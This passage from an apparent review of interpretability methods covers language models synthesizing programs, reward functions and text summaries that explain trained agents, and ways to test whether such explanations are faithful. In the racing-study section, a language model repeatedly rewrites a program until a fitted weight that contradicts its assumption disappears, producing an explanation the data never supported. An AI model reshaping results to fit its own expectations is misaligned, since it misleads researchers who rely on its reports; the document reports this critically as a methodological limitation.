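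Zhu and colleagues use the tests to examine the program's own driving, but the same method would also suit explaining a trained agent. A researcher could run each test on both the agent's recording and the program's, then compare the results. If the agent turns toward the centre in 90% of the steps off the track and the program does so in 15%, that difference identifies the rule to revise, and the language model doesn't have to read either recording. The method could still miss a difference that none of the tests measures, a weakness that Zhu and colleagues acknowledge in their own system.

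### Replaying the recording

Python also makes it easy to cheat. A program with a counter can simply list the actions:

```python
class Agent:
    moves = ["forward", "left", "forward", "forward", "right"]

    def __init__(self):
        self.step = 0

    def act(self, observation):
        move = self.moves[self.step]
        self.step += 1
        return move
```

This program perfectly matches a five-step recording without using the observations. It matches even an agent that acts differently on identical observations.

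A program that only lists the recorded actions fails when tested on a held-back part of the recording, because its list has no sixth action. But later steps of the same run are not always a sufficient test. If an agent patrols the same route repeatedly, a program that replays the route in a loop will predict the later steps as well as one that follows the walls. A new map distinguishes the two programs, so ROTE's results on a second map are more informative than its higher scores on the first.

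Limits on program size also help, and they help most with long recordings. A limit of 200 tokens leaves room for a list of 30 actions but not for one of 1,000. Bhat and colleagues built a penalty for size into their search, which looks for the program $P$ with the lowest

$$f(P)=|P|+100\,d(P).$$

Here $|P|$ is the number of rules, and $d(P)$ measures how far the program's actions are from the teacher's. For each task, an action that is missing or has the wrong details adds 1, an action that is unnecessary or out of order adds 0.5, and the total is divided by the number of actions the teacher took. If the teacher took four actions and the program leaves one out and adds an unnecessary one, the distance is 1.5/4 = 0.375. The distance also accounts for runs that end abnormally and for whether the task ended in the right state.

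A rule is worth adding only if it lowers the average distance over a batch of tasks by more than the 0.01 penalty. For example, a rule that supplies one missing action out of four in a single task lowers the distance for that task by 0.25, but lowers the average over a batch of 50 tasks by only 0.005. The search would leave this rule out, so the penalty discourages rules that fit only individual tasks. The distance also gives partial credit, which allows the search to distinguish a program with one mistake from one with ten.

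LeGris and colleagues limit the number of lines that the language model may change, so it can't just write out a person's wrong answer. A small amount of hard-coding is still possible. In one puzzle, the correct program finds the least common colour in the grid, but one changed version always uses green. Another changed version also selects different objects. Both reproduce the same person's wrong answer, so the answer alone isn't enough to tell which version matches the person's reasoning.

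### What a sensible agent would do

Language models are trained on a lot of text about tasks such as driving a car or helping a customer. A model may therefore write a program that does what a sensible agent would do, even if the recorded agent did something else.

In the racing study, for example, the language model assumed that a driver should slow down when the wheels slip, so the weight for slipping in the target-speed formula should be negative. The weight fitted to the demonstration was instead positive, at 0.17. The model treated this as an error and changed how the program measures slipping, but the new weight was 3.84. It changed the measure again and got 6.61. Finally, it rewrote the program so that the weight could not be positive, and the weight came out close to zero, at −0.004.

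This decision may have been reasonable for a program that has to drive well, since the measure of slipping was crude and could have picked up something else. The finished program scored 882, up from 766.5 before any revisions and slightly above the human driver's 871. But someone who wants to know how this driver drove should take three positive weights in a row seriously. A reader of the final program would conclude that slipping makes the driver slow down, which the data never supported.

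Bhat and colleagues measured how far a language model can get without any recordings. They had Claude Sonnet 4.5 improve a simple handwritten program for telecom support, using only information about whether the practice tasks succeeded. With Nemotron 3.5 Lightning as the model under guidance, the results on new tasks were:

| Help for the model | Telecom tasks solved |
|---|---|
| None | 47.4% |
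| Handwritten program | 68.4% |
| The same program improved without the teacher's traces | 75.4% |
| The same program improved with the teacher's traces | 94.4% |

The traces helped, but they may not account for the whole 19-point difference, because the version without them also lacked the 37 operations. The 75.4% is more troubling for explanation, because a program can do most of the job well without containing any information about the agent it supposedly describes. Even agreement with the agent is good evidence only if it includes situations where the agent does something surprising.

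One remedy is to show the language model counterexamples, the steps where its program and the agent disagree. ROTE makes little use of them because it asks for a replacement only if a program crashes or matches none of the 20 recorded actions. A program that guessed at random among six actions would have a 97% chance of matching at least one. Jha and colleagues found that writing a new program worked better than repairing the old one, but they tested this on programs that crashed, using small language models.

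### Writing the goal as code

Counterexamples play a larger role in *GRACE* (Generating Rewards As CodE; Sapora, Hjelm and colleagues, 2026), which uses a language model for inverse reinforcement learning, the task of working out a reward from behaviour. The model writes a reward function, a program that takes a state and returns a number for how desirable that state is. This avoids describing long behaviour step by step, and the hope is that the goal is much simpler to write down than the behaviour that achieves it.

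GRACE starts with recordings of an expert and of an agent that acts at random. A good reward function $r$ gives high values to the states that the expert visits, $S_e$, and low values to the others, $S_n$. The search measures this with

$$f(r)=\mathbb{E}_{s\sim S_e}[\log D_r(s)]+\mathbb{E}_{s\sim S_n}[\log(1-D_r(s))],$$

where $D_r(s)$ is a number between 0 and 1 that rises with the reward and acts as a guess at whether the state came from the expert. The system keeps a population of reward functions and asks the language model to improve the better ones. Each prompt contains states that the current function gets wrong, along with the values it gave them.

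The best function then serves as the reward for training a new agent. If the agent earns a high reward without behaving like the expert, the system adds the states it visits to $S_n$, and the language model has to write a function that no longer rewards them. The system thus produces its own counterexamples, including some that no existing recording contained.

Sapora and colleagues tested GRACE on four simulated robots. Agents trained on rewards written by the open model Qwen3-Coder-30B earned between 83% and 98% as much as agents trained on the real reward. GRACE used about 2,000 language model calls per robot. In BabyAI, a collection of maze-like tasks, the training data included eight expert runs per task, and the expert was a handwritten program.

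A reward function doesn't get longer as the run does. For the maze agent of 2023, "1 at the exit, 0 everywhere else" would fit a run of 100 steps as well as a run of five. But a reward function doesn't specify actions. To predict actions from it, someone has to work out the best policy for it, and in GRACE this means training another neural network that people can't read.

The prediction can also be wrong, because trained agents do not always pursue their goals well. For example, the 2023 maze agent turned left three times where a single right turn would have brought it to the exit sooner. A program that describes the agent's actions can include this habit, but a prediction based on the reward function would miss it.

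## Whether a matching program is a true and readable explanation

A program that matches an agent's actions also gives a reason for each one, such as a wall ahead. The reason can be wrong even when the program matches every action, and a correct reason is of little use to someone who can't follow the program.

### From a program to a picture

Eberhardinger and colleagues turn a program into an explanation by running it on a recorded state and logging every function call with its inputs. They follow the call graph, which records which function calls which, and highlight the grid cells that the program checks. Each step produces a picture of the maze with the agent in blue and those cells in yellow.

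Their main example is the DreamCoder program that matches 24 steps in the maze with a single call to the library function `f5`. Written out in Python, it does the following:

```python
def act(grid, direction):
    expected = "goal" if direction == 3 else "empty"
    as_expected = grid[0][3] == expected
    if grid[2][1] == "empty" and as_expected:
        target = grid[1][0]
    else:
        target = "wall"
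    return "left" if grid[2][1] == target else "forward"
```

As before, (2, 1) is the cell in front of the agent, (1, 0) is the cell on the agent's left, and (0, 3) is three cells ahead and two to the left.

On the fourth view of the five-step recording shown earlier, where the agent looks down an open corridor, the program runs like this:

1. The direction is 1, so `expected` is "empty".
2. The program looks up (0, 3) and finds a wall, which is not what it expected.
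3. It looks up (2, 1) and finds an empty cell. Only one of the two conditions holds, so `target` is "wall".
4. It looks up (2, 1) again. An empty cell is not a wall, so the answer is "forward".

The colours show which cells the program reads, including some that make no difference to its answer. The picture for this step would colour (0, 3) and (2, 1), although only (2, 1) affected the choice. If (0, 3) were empty, `target` would become the wall on the agent's left, and the answer would still be "forward". A reader might wrongly conclude from the picture that both cells mattered.

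The program is small enough to check completely. It reads three cells with three possible contents each, plus one of four directions, which gives $3^3\times 4=108$ situations. In 104 of them it gives the same answer as the corridor program, which turns left at a wall and otherwise goes forward. In the other four, the cells ahead and on the left are both empty, (0, 3) has the expected content, and the program turns left. Taking an opening on the left is sensible in a maze, but it is much less clear why doing so should depend on a cell three steps ahead, or why that cell must contain the goal when the agent faces direction 3. The agent may really have these quirks, or the search may have added the conditions to fit a few awkward steps, and the pictures look the same in both cases.

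### One recording, several reasons

Some matching programs explain the agent's actions in ways that are hard to believe. The program from the workshop paper that compares two cells turns left if (2, 1), directly ahead, has the same contents as (3, 2), which is two cells ahead and one to the right. In one of the pictures that Eberhardinger and colleagues print, both cells are empty, so the agent supposedly turns left because they match. If there were a wall ahead and (3, 2) were empty, the program would walk into the wall, which a trained agent probably wouldn't do.

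In the workshop experiments, the search methods and the language models also produced programs that passed the matching test but explained the agent's actions in systematically different ways. The search methods' programs always checked the corner cell (0, 0), while the language models' programs often checked the cell in front of the agent.

To see how this can happen, suppose that in some recording the corner is a wall exactly when the cell ahead is. Two programs then match every step:

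| Cell ahead | Corner | In the recording? | Turns left at a wall ahead | Turns left at a wall in the corner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| wall | wall | yes | left | left |
| empty | empty | yes | forward | forward |
| wall | empty | no | left | forward |
| empty | wall | no | forward | left |

Changing one cell in a view can separate the two programs, while collecting more views like the first two rows can't. A researcher takes a recorded view with a wall in both places, clears only the corner, and gives the new view to the agent's network. If the network still turns left, the corner program is wrong, and if it goes forward, the other program is wrong.

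Two other rules also match the recording. In one, the agent turns left only if both cells are walls, and in the other, it turns left if either one is. A second query, with a wall added to the corner of an open view, is also worthwhile because each of the four rules predicts a different pair of answers to the two queries.

The number of possible rules grows quickly when more cells agree. If $k$ cells always have the same content as one another, either all walls or all empty, the recording covers two of their $2^k$ combinations. With two possible actions, the number of rules that match it is

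$$2^{\,2^k-2},$$

which is 4 for two cells, 64 for three and 16,384 for four. The search returns only a few of these, and which ones depends on the language and the order of the search.

Editing one cell of a view may produce a view that no maze could contain, and the network's response to it may be weak evidence of how it normally behaves. A researcher can avoid this problem by building a maze in which the two cells differ. If the agent has a memory, the researcher also has to replay the run up to the step being tested before showing the new view.

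### Are longer matches more reliable?

Eberhardinger and colleagues acknowledge that their explanations can be incorrect because the programs imitate only pieces of the agent's runs. They add that programs that imitate longer pieces are more reliable because they explain more of the policy.

There is something to this. Suppose that the corner and the cell ahead differ in 1% of the states the agent visits, and treat the steps as independent. The chance that a recording of $n$ steps includes at least one such state is

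$$1-0.99^{\,n},$$

or 5% for 5 steps, 21% for 24 and about 40% for 50. A longer recording is therefore more likely to expose a program that checks the wrong cell. But if the two cells never differ on the agent's usual routes, even 1,000 steps won't help, whereas a single edited view might settle the matter.

Length is also a poor measure of how hard a recording is to match, since the program `forward` matches even a long walk down a straight corridor. Longer recordings tend to need longer programs, which leave more room for odd conditions like the one about direction 3. The claim is most convincing when two programs are about the same size and one matches a longer recording with more decisions.

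### Ways to test an explanation

Four kinds of test go beyond matching recorded actions:

| Test | Procedure | What it can expose | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unseen states | Compare program and agent on new runs or new maps | A program that replays its recording | Features that always occur together |
| Altered states | Change one feature and query the agent again | Reliance on the wrong feature | Features that nobody thought to change |
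| Closed loop | Let the program act and query the agent in each state it reaches | Errors in states the agent rarely visits | Differences in states that neither visits |
| Replacement | Put the program in the place of the network or one of its parts | Information that the program leaves out | Errors in a part that hardly matters |

ROTE's predictions on a second map are an example of the first test. The first two tests are more efficient if the tester can query the agent, because the tester can then choose the states. In a Stanford student project, *Learning Interpretable Code Explanations of LLM Behavior*, Tey and Jiang trained a language model with 8 billion parameters to choose inputs in this way. The model has up to five turns to try inputs on a hidden function, observe the outputs and revise a Python program that should reproduce them. On 11 functions not used in training, its programs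 gave the right output in 61% of test cases on average, up from 28% before training. After training, the model more often tried boundary cases such as zero, negative numbers and empty lists.

A smaller model given 100 ready-made examples of each function reached 91%. Tey and Jiang attribute the gap to the difficulty of choosing good inputs. That may be part of the reason, but the smaller model was apparently trained on the same 11 functions, so the comparison is uneven.

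Tey and Jiang also searched for programs that describe Gemini 2.5 Flash, a commercial language model. When Gemini had to pick its favourite of two numbers, the program "always the second" predicted 72% of its choices, and they conclude that Gemini favours whatever comes last. The evidence as they describe it doesn't rule out that Gemini tends to pick certain numbers, which happened to come second more often. Asking again with each pair reversed would distinguish the two explanations, because Gemini should switch numbers if it chooses by position but keep the same number if it chooses by value.

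### The same actions from a different computation

Even a program that agrees with the network in every possible state may not describe how the network works. Two sorting programs can always produce the same output even though one repeatedly picks out the smallest remaining number and the other splits the list in half, sorts the halves and merges them. Likewise, a maze network might estimate the future reward of each action and choose the action with the highest estimate, without any step that corresponds to the program's "check for a wall ahead".

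Tey and Jiang use "behavioural faithfulness" to mean agreement with what a model does and "mechanistic faithfulness" to mean agreement with its inner workings. Behavioural faithfulness is enough for predicting an agent's actions. Mechanistic faithfulness matters when someone changes the network, for example by training it further, because two networks with identical behaviour can respond differently to the same training. A program that describes only their behaviour doesn't show this difference.

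Testing mechanistic faithfulness requires looking inside the network. In *Explaining Attention with Program Synthesis*, Hayes, Li and Andreas (2026) did this for language models, replacing some attention heads with Python programs. An attention head sets how much information each token in a text takes from each of the other tokens. These weights form a table $A$ whose rows each add up to 1. The program receives only the text and has to produce a similar table $\hat{A}$.

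Hayes and colleagues recorded these tables on simple children's stories and gave Claude Sonnet 4 a summary of the largest weights. Claude wrote candidate programs for each head and revised the best one once, after seeing where it did well and badly. This produced 1,664 programs, one for each head in four models, for about $150. The score for a program is

$$\mathrm{IoU}(A,\hat{A})=\frac{\sum_{i,j}\min(A_{ij},\hat{A}_{ij})}{\sum_{i,j}\max(A_{ij},\hat{A}_{ij})}.$$

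If the program's rows also add up to 1 and the program puts a share $m$ of the weight in the right places, the score is $m/(2-m)$, so a score of 70% means about 82% of the weight is in the right places. With the best program for each head, the score averaged 69% for GPT-2, 74% for TinyLlama and 79% for a Llama model with 3 billion parameters.

Claude wrote a program for each head, but the program that fitted a head best was almost always one written for a different head. This was true of 95.8% of the heads in GPT-2 and 99.9% in TinyLlama.

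The replacement test puts a program's table into the running model in place of the head's own. Hayes and colleagues replaced the best-matched heads first and measured perplexity, which rises as the model gets worse at predicting the next token. Replacing a quarter of the heads raised it by as little as 16% on average across three models. This figure is hard to interpret on its own, because many heads do little and losing them may barely affect the model, so the researchers ran two controls. When they gave heads programs of the wrong kind, perplexity rose by more than 1,000% within the first 5 to 10% of heads replaced. When they switched the heads off instead, GPT-2 and Llama did worse than with the programs at every level tested. In TinyLlama, however, switching heads off did no more harm than replacing them until about a quarter of the heads were gone. Most of its best-matched heads probably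 attend mainly to the first token and contribute little, so the small rise in perplexity from replacing them is weak evidence that the programs are right.

The programs also determine only where a head attends, and the neural network still supplies the information the head takes from there.

Comparing an explanation of part of a model with switching that part off is a demanding test, and explanations don't always pass it. *Can We Partially Rewrite Transformers in Natural Language?* described the neurons in part of a language model in ordinary sentences. A second language model used these descriptions to predict how active each neuron would be, and its predictions replaced the real activity. This damaged the first model by a statistically similar amount to setting the part's whole output to zero.

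The maze studies could use a similar control. If a program chooses the agent's actions, its reward should be compared with that of a trivial program such as `forward`. A matching score should be compared with the score for always choosing the agent's most common action, which could be high in a maze with long corridors.

### Measuring readability without readers

Testing whether people understand a program is expensive, so researchers have looked for substitutes. In *Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs*, Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues (2025) trained about 40,000 small policies, including decision trees, linear formulas and small networks, to imitate neural agents. They used the time a computer needs to choose one action as a proxy for the effort of tracing one decision, and the policy's size in bytes as a proxy for the effort of reading all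 of it.

Before measuring, they "unfold" each policy by writing out every operation in sequence as plain Python. Without this step, policies of the same type got nearly the same score whatever their size, because calls to ready-made functions hid most of the operations. The maze program that consists of one call to `f5` would also look simpler than it is if it weren't unfolded.

Trees were more readable than networks when readability was measured by computing time, but when it was measured by size, a network could do better than a tree with a similar number of parameters. The results differ because a tree may have many branches but uses only one path through them for each decision. The best compromise between readability and reward also depended on the task, with a small network best for landing a spacecraft and a tree best for Pong.

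The two measures are broadly consistent with earlier user studies, in which people found decision trees easier to understand than models made of equations. But a short, fast policy can still be hard to interpret. Kohler and colleagues print one for mountain car that computes three weighted sums of position and velocity and picks the action with the largest. It takes some algebra to see that near the bottom of the valley, at position −0.5, this policy pushes left if the car is moving left faster than about 0.009. Otherwise it pushes right, except near top speed, where it coasts. Hein and colleagues' evolved equation directly gives almost the same rule, which is to push in the direction the car is already moving.

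Bashir, Bowling and Lelis (2023), in *Assessing the Interpretability of Programmatic Policies with Large Language Models*, use language models as readers. One model describes a program in words, and a second tries to rebuild the program from the description. The more the rebuilt program resembles the original, the higher the score, which they call LINT. They tested the score on obfuscated programs, which are rewritten to be confusing without changing what they do. They assumed that people would find these programs harder to understand, and the scores were consistent with that assumption.

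This measure can detect confusing structure that size and speed miss. However, a description that restates the code line by line would make the code easy to rebuild without explaining it, so the score is meaningful only if the descriptions summarize. Language models may also be able to handle code that most people could not follow.

None of these measures tests whether an explanation is true. If the corridor program checked (0, 0) instead of (2, 1), its length, running speed and ease of description would stay the same. It would therefore score as equally readable, even though it would give the wrong reason for every turn.

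### What people prefer and what they learn

*From Actions to Words* (Admoni, Hallak and colleagues, 2026), the largest study with human readers, tested written summaries instead of programs. Its system, SySLLM, uses fixed rules to convert what an agent sees and does into text, and GPT-4 Turbo summarizes 50 runs of the agent. The system generates several summaries and keeps one that is neither the most generic nor the most unusual. One summary describes an agent with a narrow field of view as following the wall on its right.

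To check SySLLM's summaries, experts watched videos of the agents and wrote their own. On average, SySLLM covered 84% of the experts' points, and the experts accepted 84% of SySLLM's, counting partial matches as half. For one agent, every expert who judged it rejected SySLLM's claim that the agent often checks for walls in its path and in neighbouring cells. The claim is about what the agent attends to, which a video can't easily show.

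Admoni and colleagues recruited 200 people online and analysed the answers of 192. The participants watched two minutes of an agent unlocking a door in a grid world, then compared SySLLM's text summary with a highlights video. Of these participants, 75.5% preferred the text, and they rated it higher on every question about quality.

In the second task, participants received either a written summary or a highlight video of an agent and had to say which of three short clips showed the same agent. Both groups did better than chance, and their accuracy did not differ significantly for any of the three agents. For the agent with the narrow field of view, though, participants who read the summary were significantly more confident than those who watched the video.

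The participants' comments help to explain the preference. *SySLLM* (Admoni, Ben-Porat and Amir, 2025), an earlier report on the same study, quotes one participant who noticed the agent turning at seemingly random corners and wrote that "The summary explains why." But the language model had seen only descriptions of the agent's observations, actions and rewards, so it had to infer any reason it gave from the agent's behaviour. Readers can also mistake a synthesized program for the agent's actual reasons, perhaps more easily because a program looks so exact.

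The study can't show whether programs are better or worse than text or video, because no participant saw a program. It recruited native English speakers without selecting for programming experience, so many of them might have struggled with Lisp or Python. A fair comparison would need readers who can program. Bashir and colleagues knew of no earlier systematic evaluation of how readable programmatic policies are, and they suspected that the cost of finding qualified readers was the reason. The editing experiment with LEAPS programs involved only three people, and it measured the reward of their edited programs. The earlier user studies that Kohler and colleagues cite compared types of model, such as trees and equations, and did not test synthesized explanations of trained agents.

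A more useful study would ask people to read a program and then predict what the agent does in new states. It should also give some readers a program that matches the agent's actions for the wrong reason, such as the one that checks the corner. If those readers were as confident as the others, that would show how easily a readable program can mislead.

### Long programs, loops and memory

The 24-step maze program has only 108 situations to check because it reads so little. Each additional cell triples the number. A program that reads ten cells and the direction has 236,196 situations, which a computer can still check in moments, but one that reads all 25 has about 3.4 trillion. When there are too many situations to check one by one, verification requires a solver that reasons about many states at once, like the one Bastani and colleagues used to verify VIPER's trees.

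Python adds loops, which complicate both reading and checking. A solver can handle a loop with a known limit by unfolding it into copies of the same few lines. For example, the function that predicts where a ball will land on a 10×10 grid repeats its loop fewer than ten times. A person can read the loop more easily than the copies, but Kohler and colleagues' method would measure the copies. They note that if the number of repetitions depends on the state, the size of the unfolded program changes from step to step, and their measure would need a new definition.

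Programs with memory are harder to check. A program that remembers which cells of a 10×10 grid it has visited can have $2^{100}$ (about $10^{30}$) different memory states. That is too many to check one by one, but doing so may be unnecessary if the program uses a recognizable algorithm. For example, breadth-first search also records visited cells, and there is a short general proof that it finds a shortest path in any maze. A long program made of familiar parts can therefore be easier to check than a short one, but a page of special cases that a language model has tuned to one recording can't be checked this way.

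A policy doesn't have to be a program to be verifiable. Kohler and colleagues used a solver to check properties of small neural networks that control simulated robots. The checks took at most a couple of seconds on average, but the time rose steeply as the networks grew. A small network can thus be easier to verify than a large program, though it may be harder to read.

In all of these cases, a solver answers only the questions people give it. For a spacecraft, an engineer might ask whether the policy fires the engine toward the ground in any state close to the ground. Kohler and colleagues generated their questions at random, and they regard finding a set that covers every danger as an unsolved problem. Readability helps most here, because people can learn which questions to ask by reading the program, as they did with Videau's landing program.
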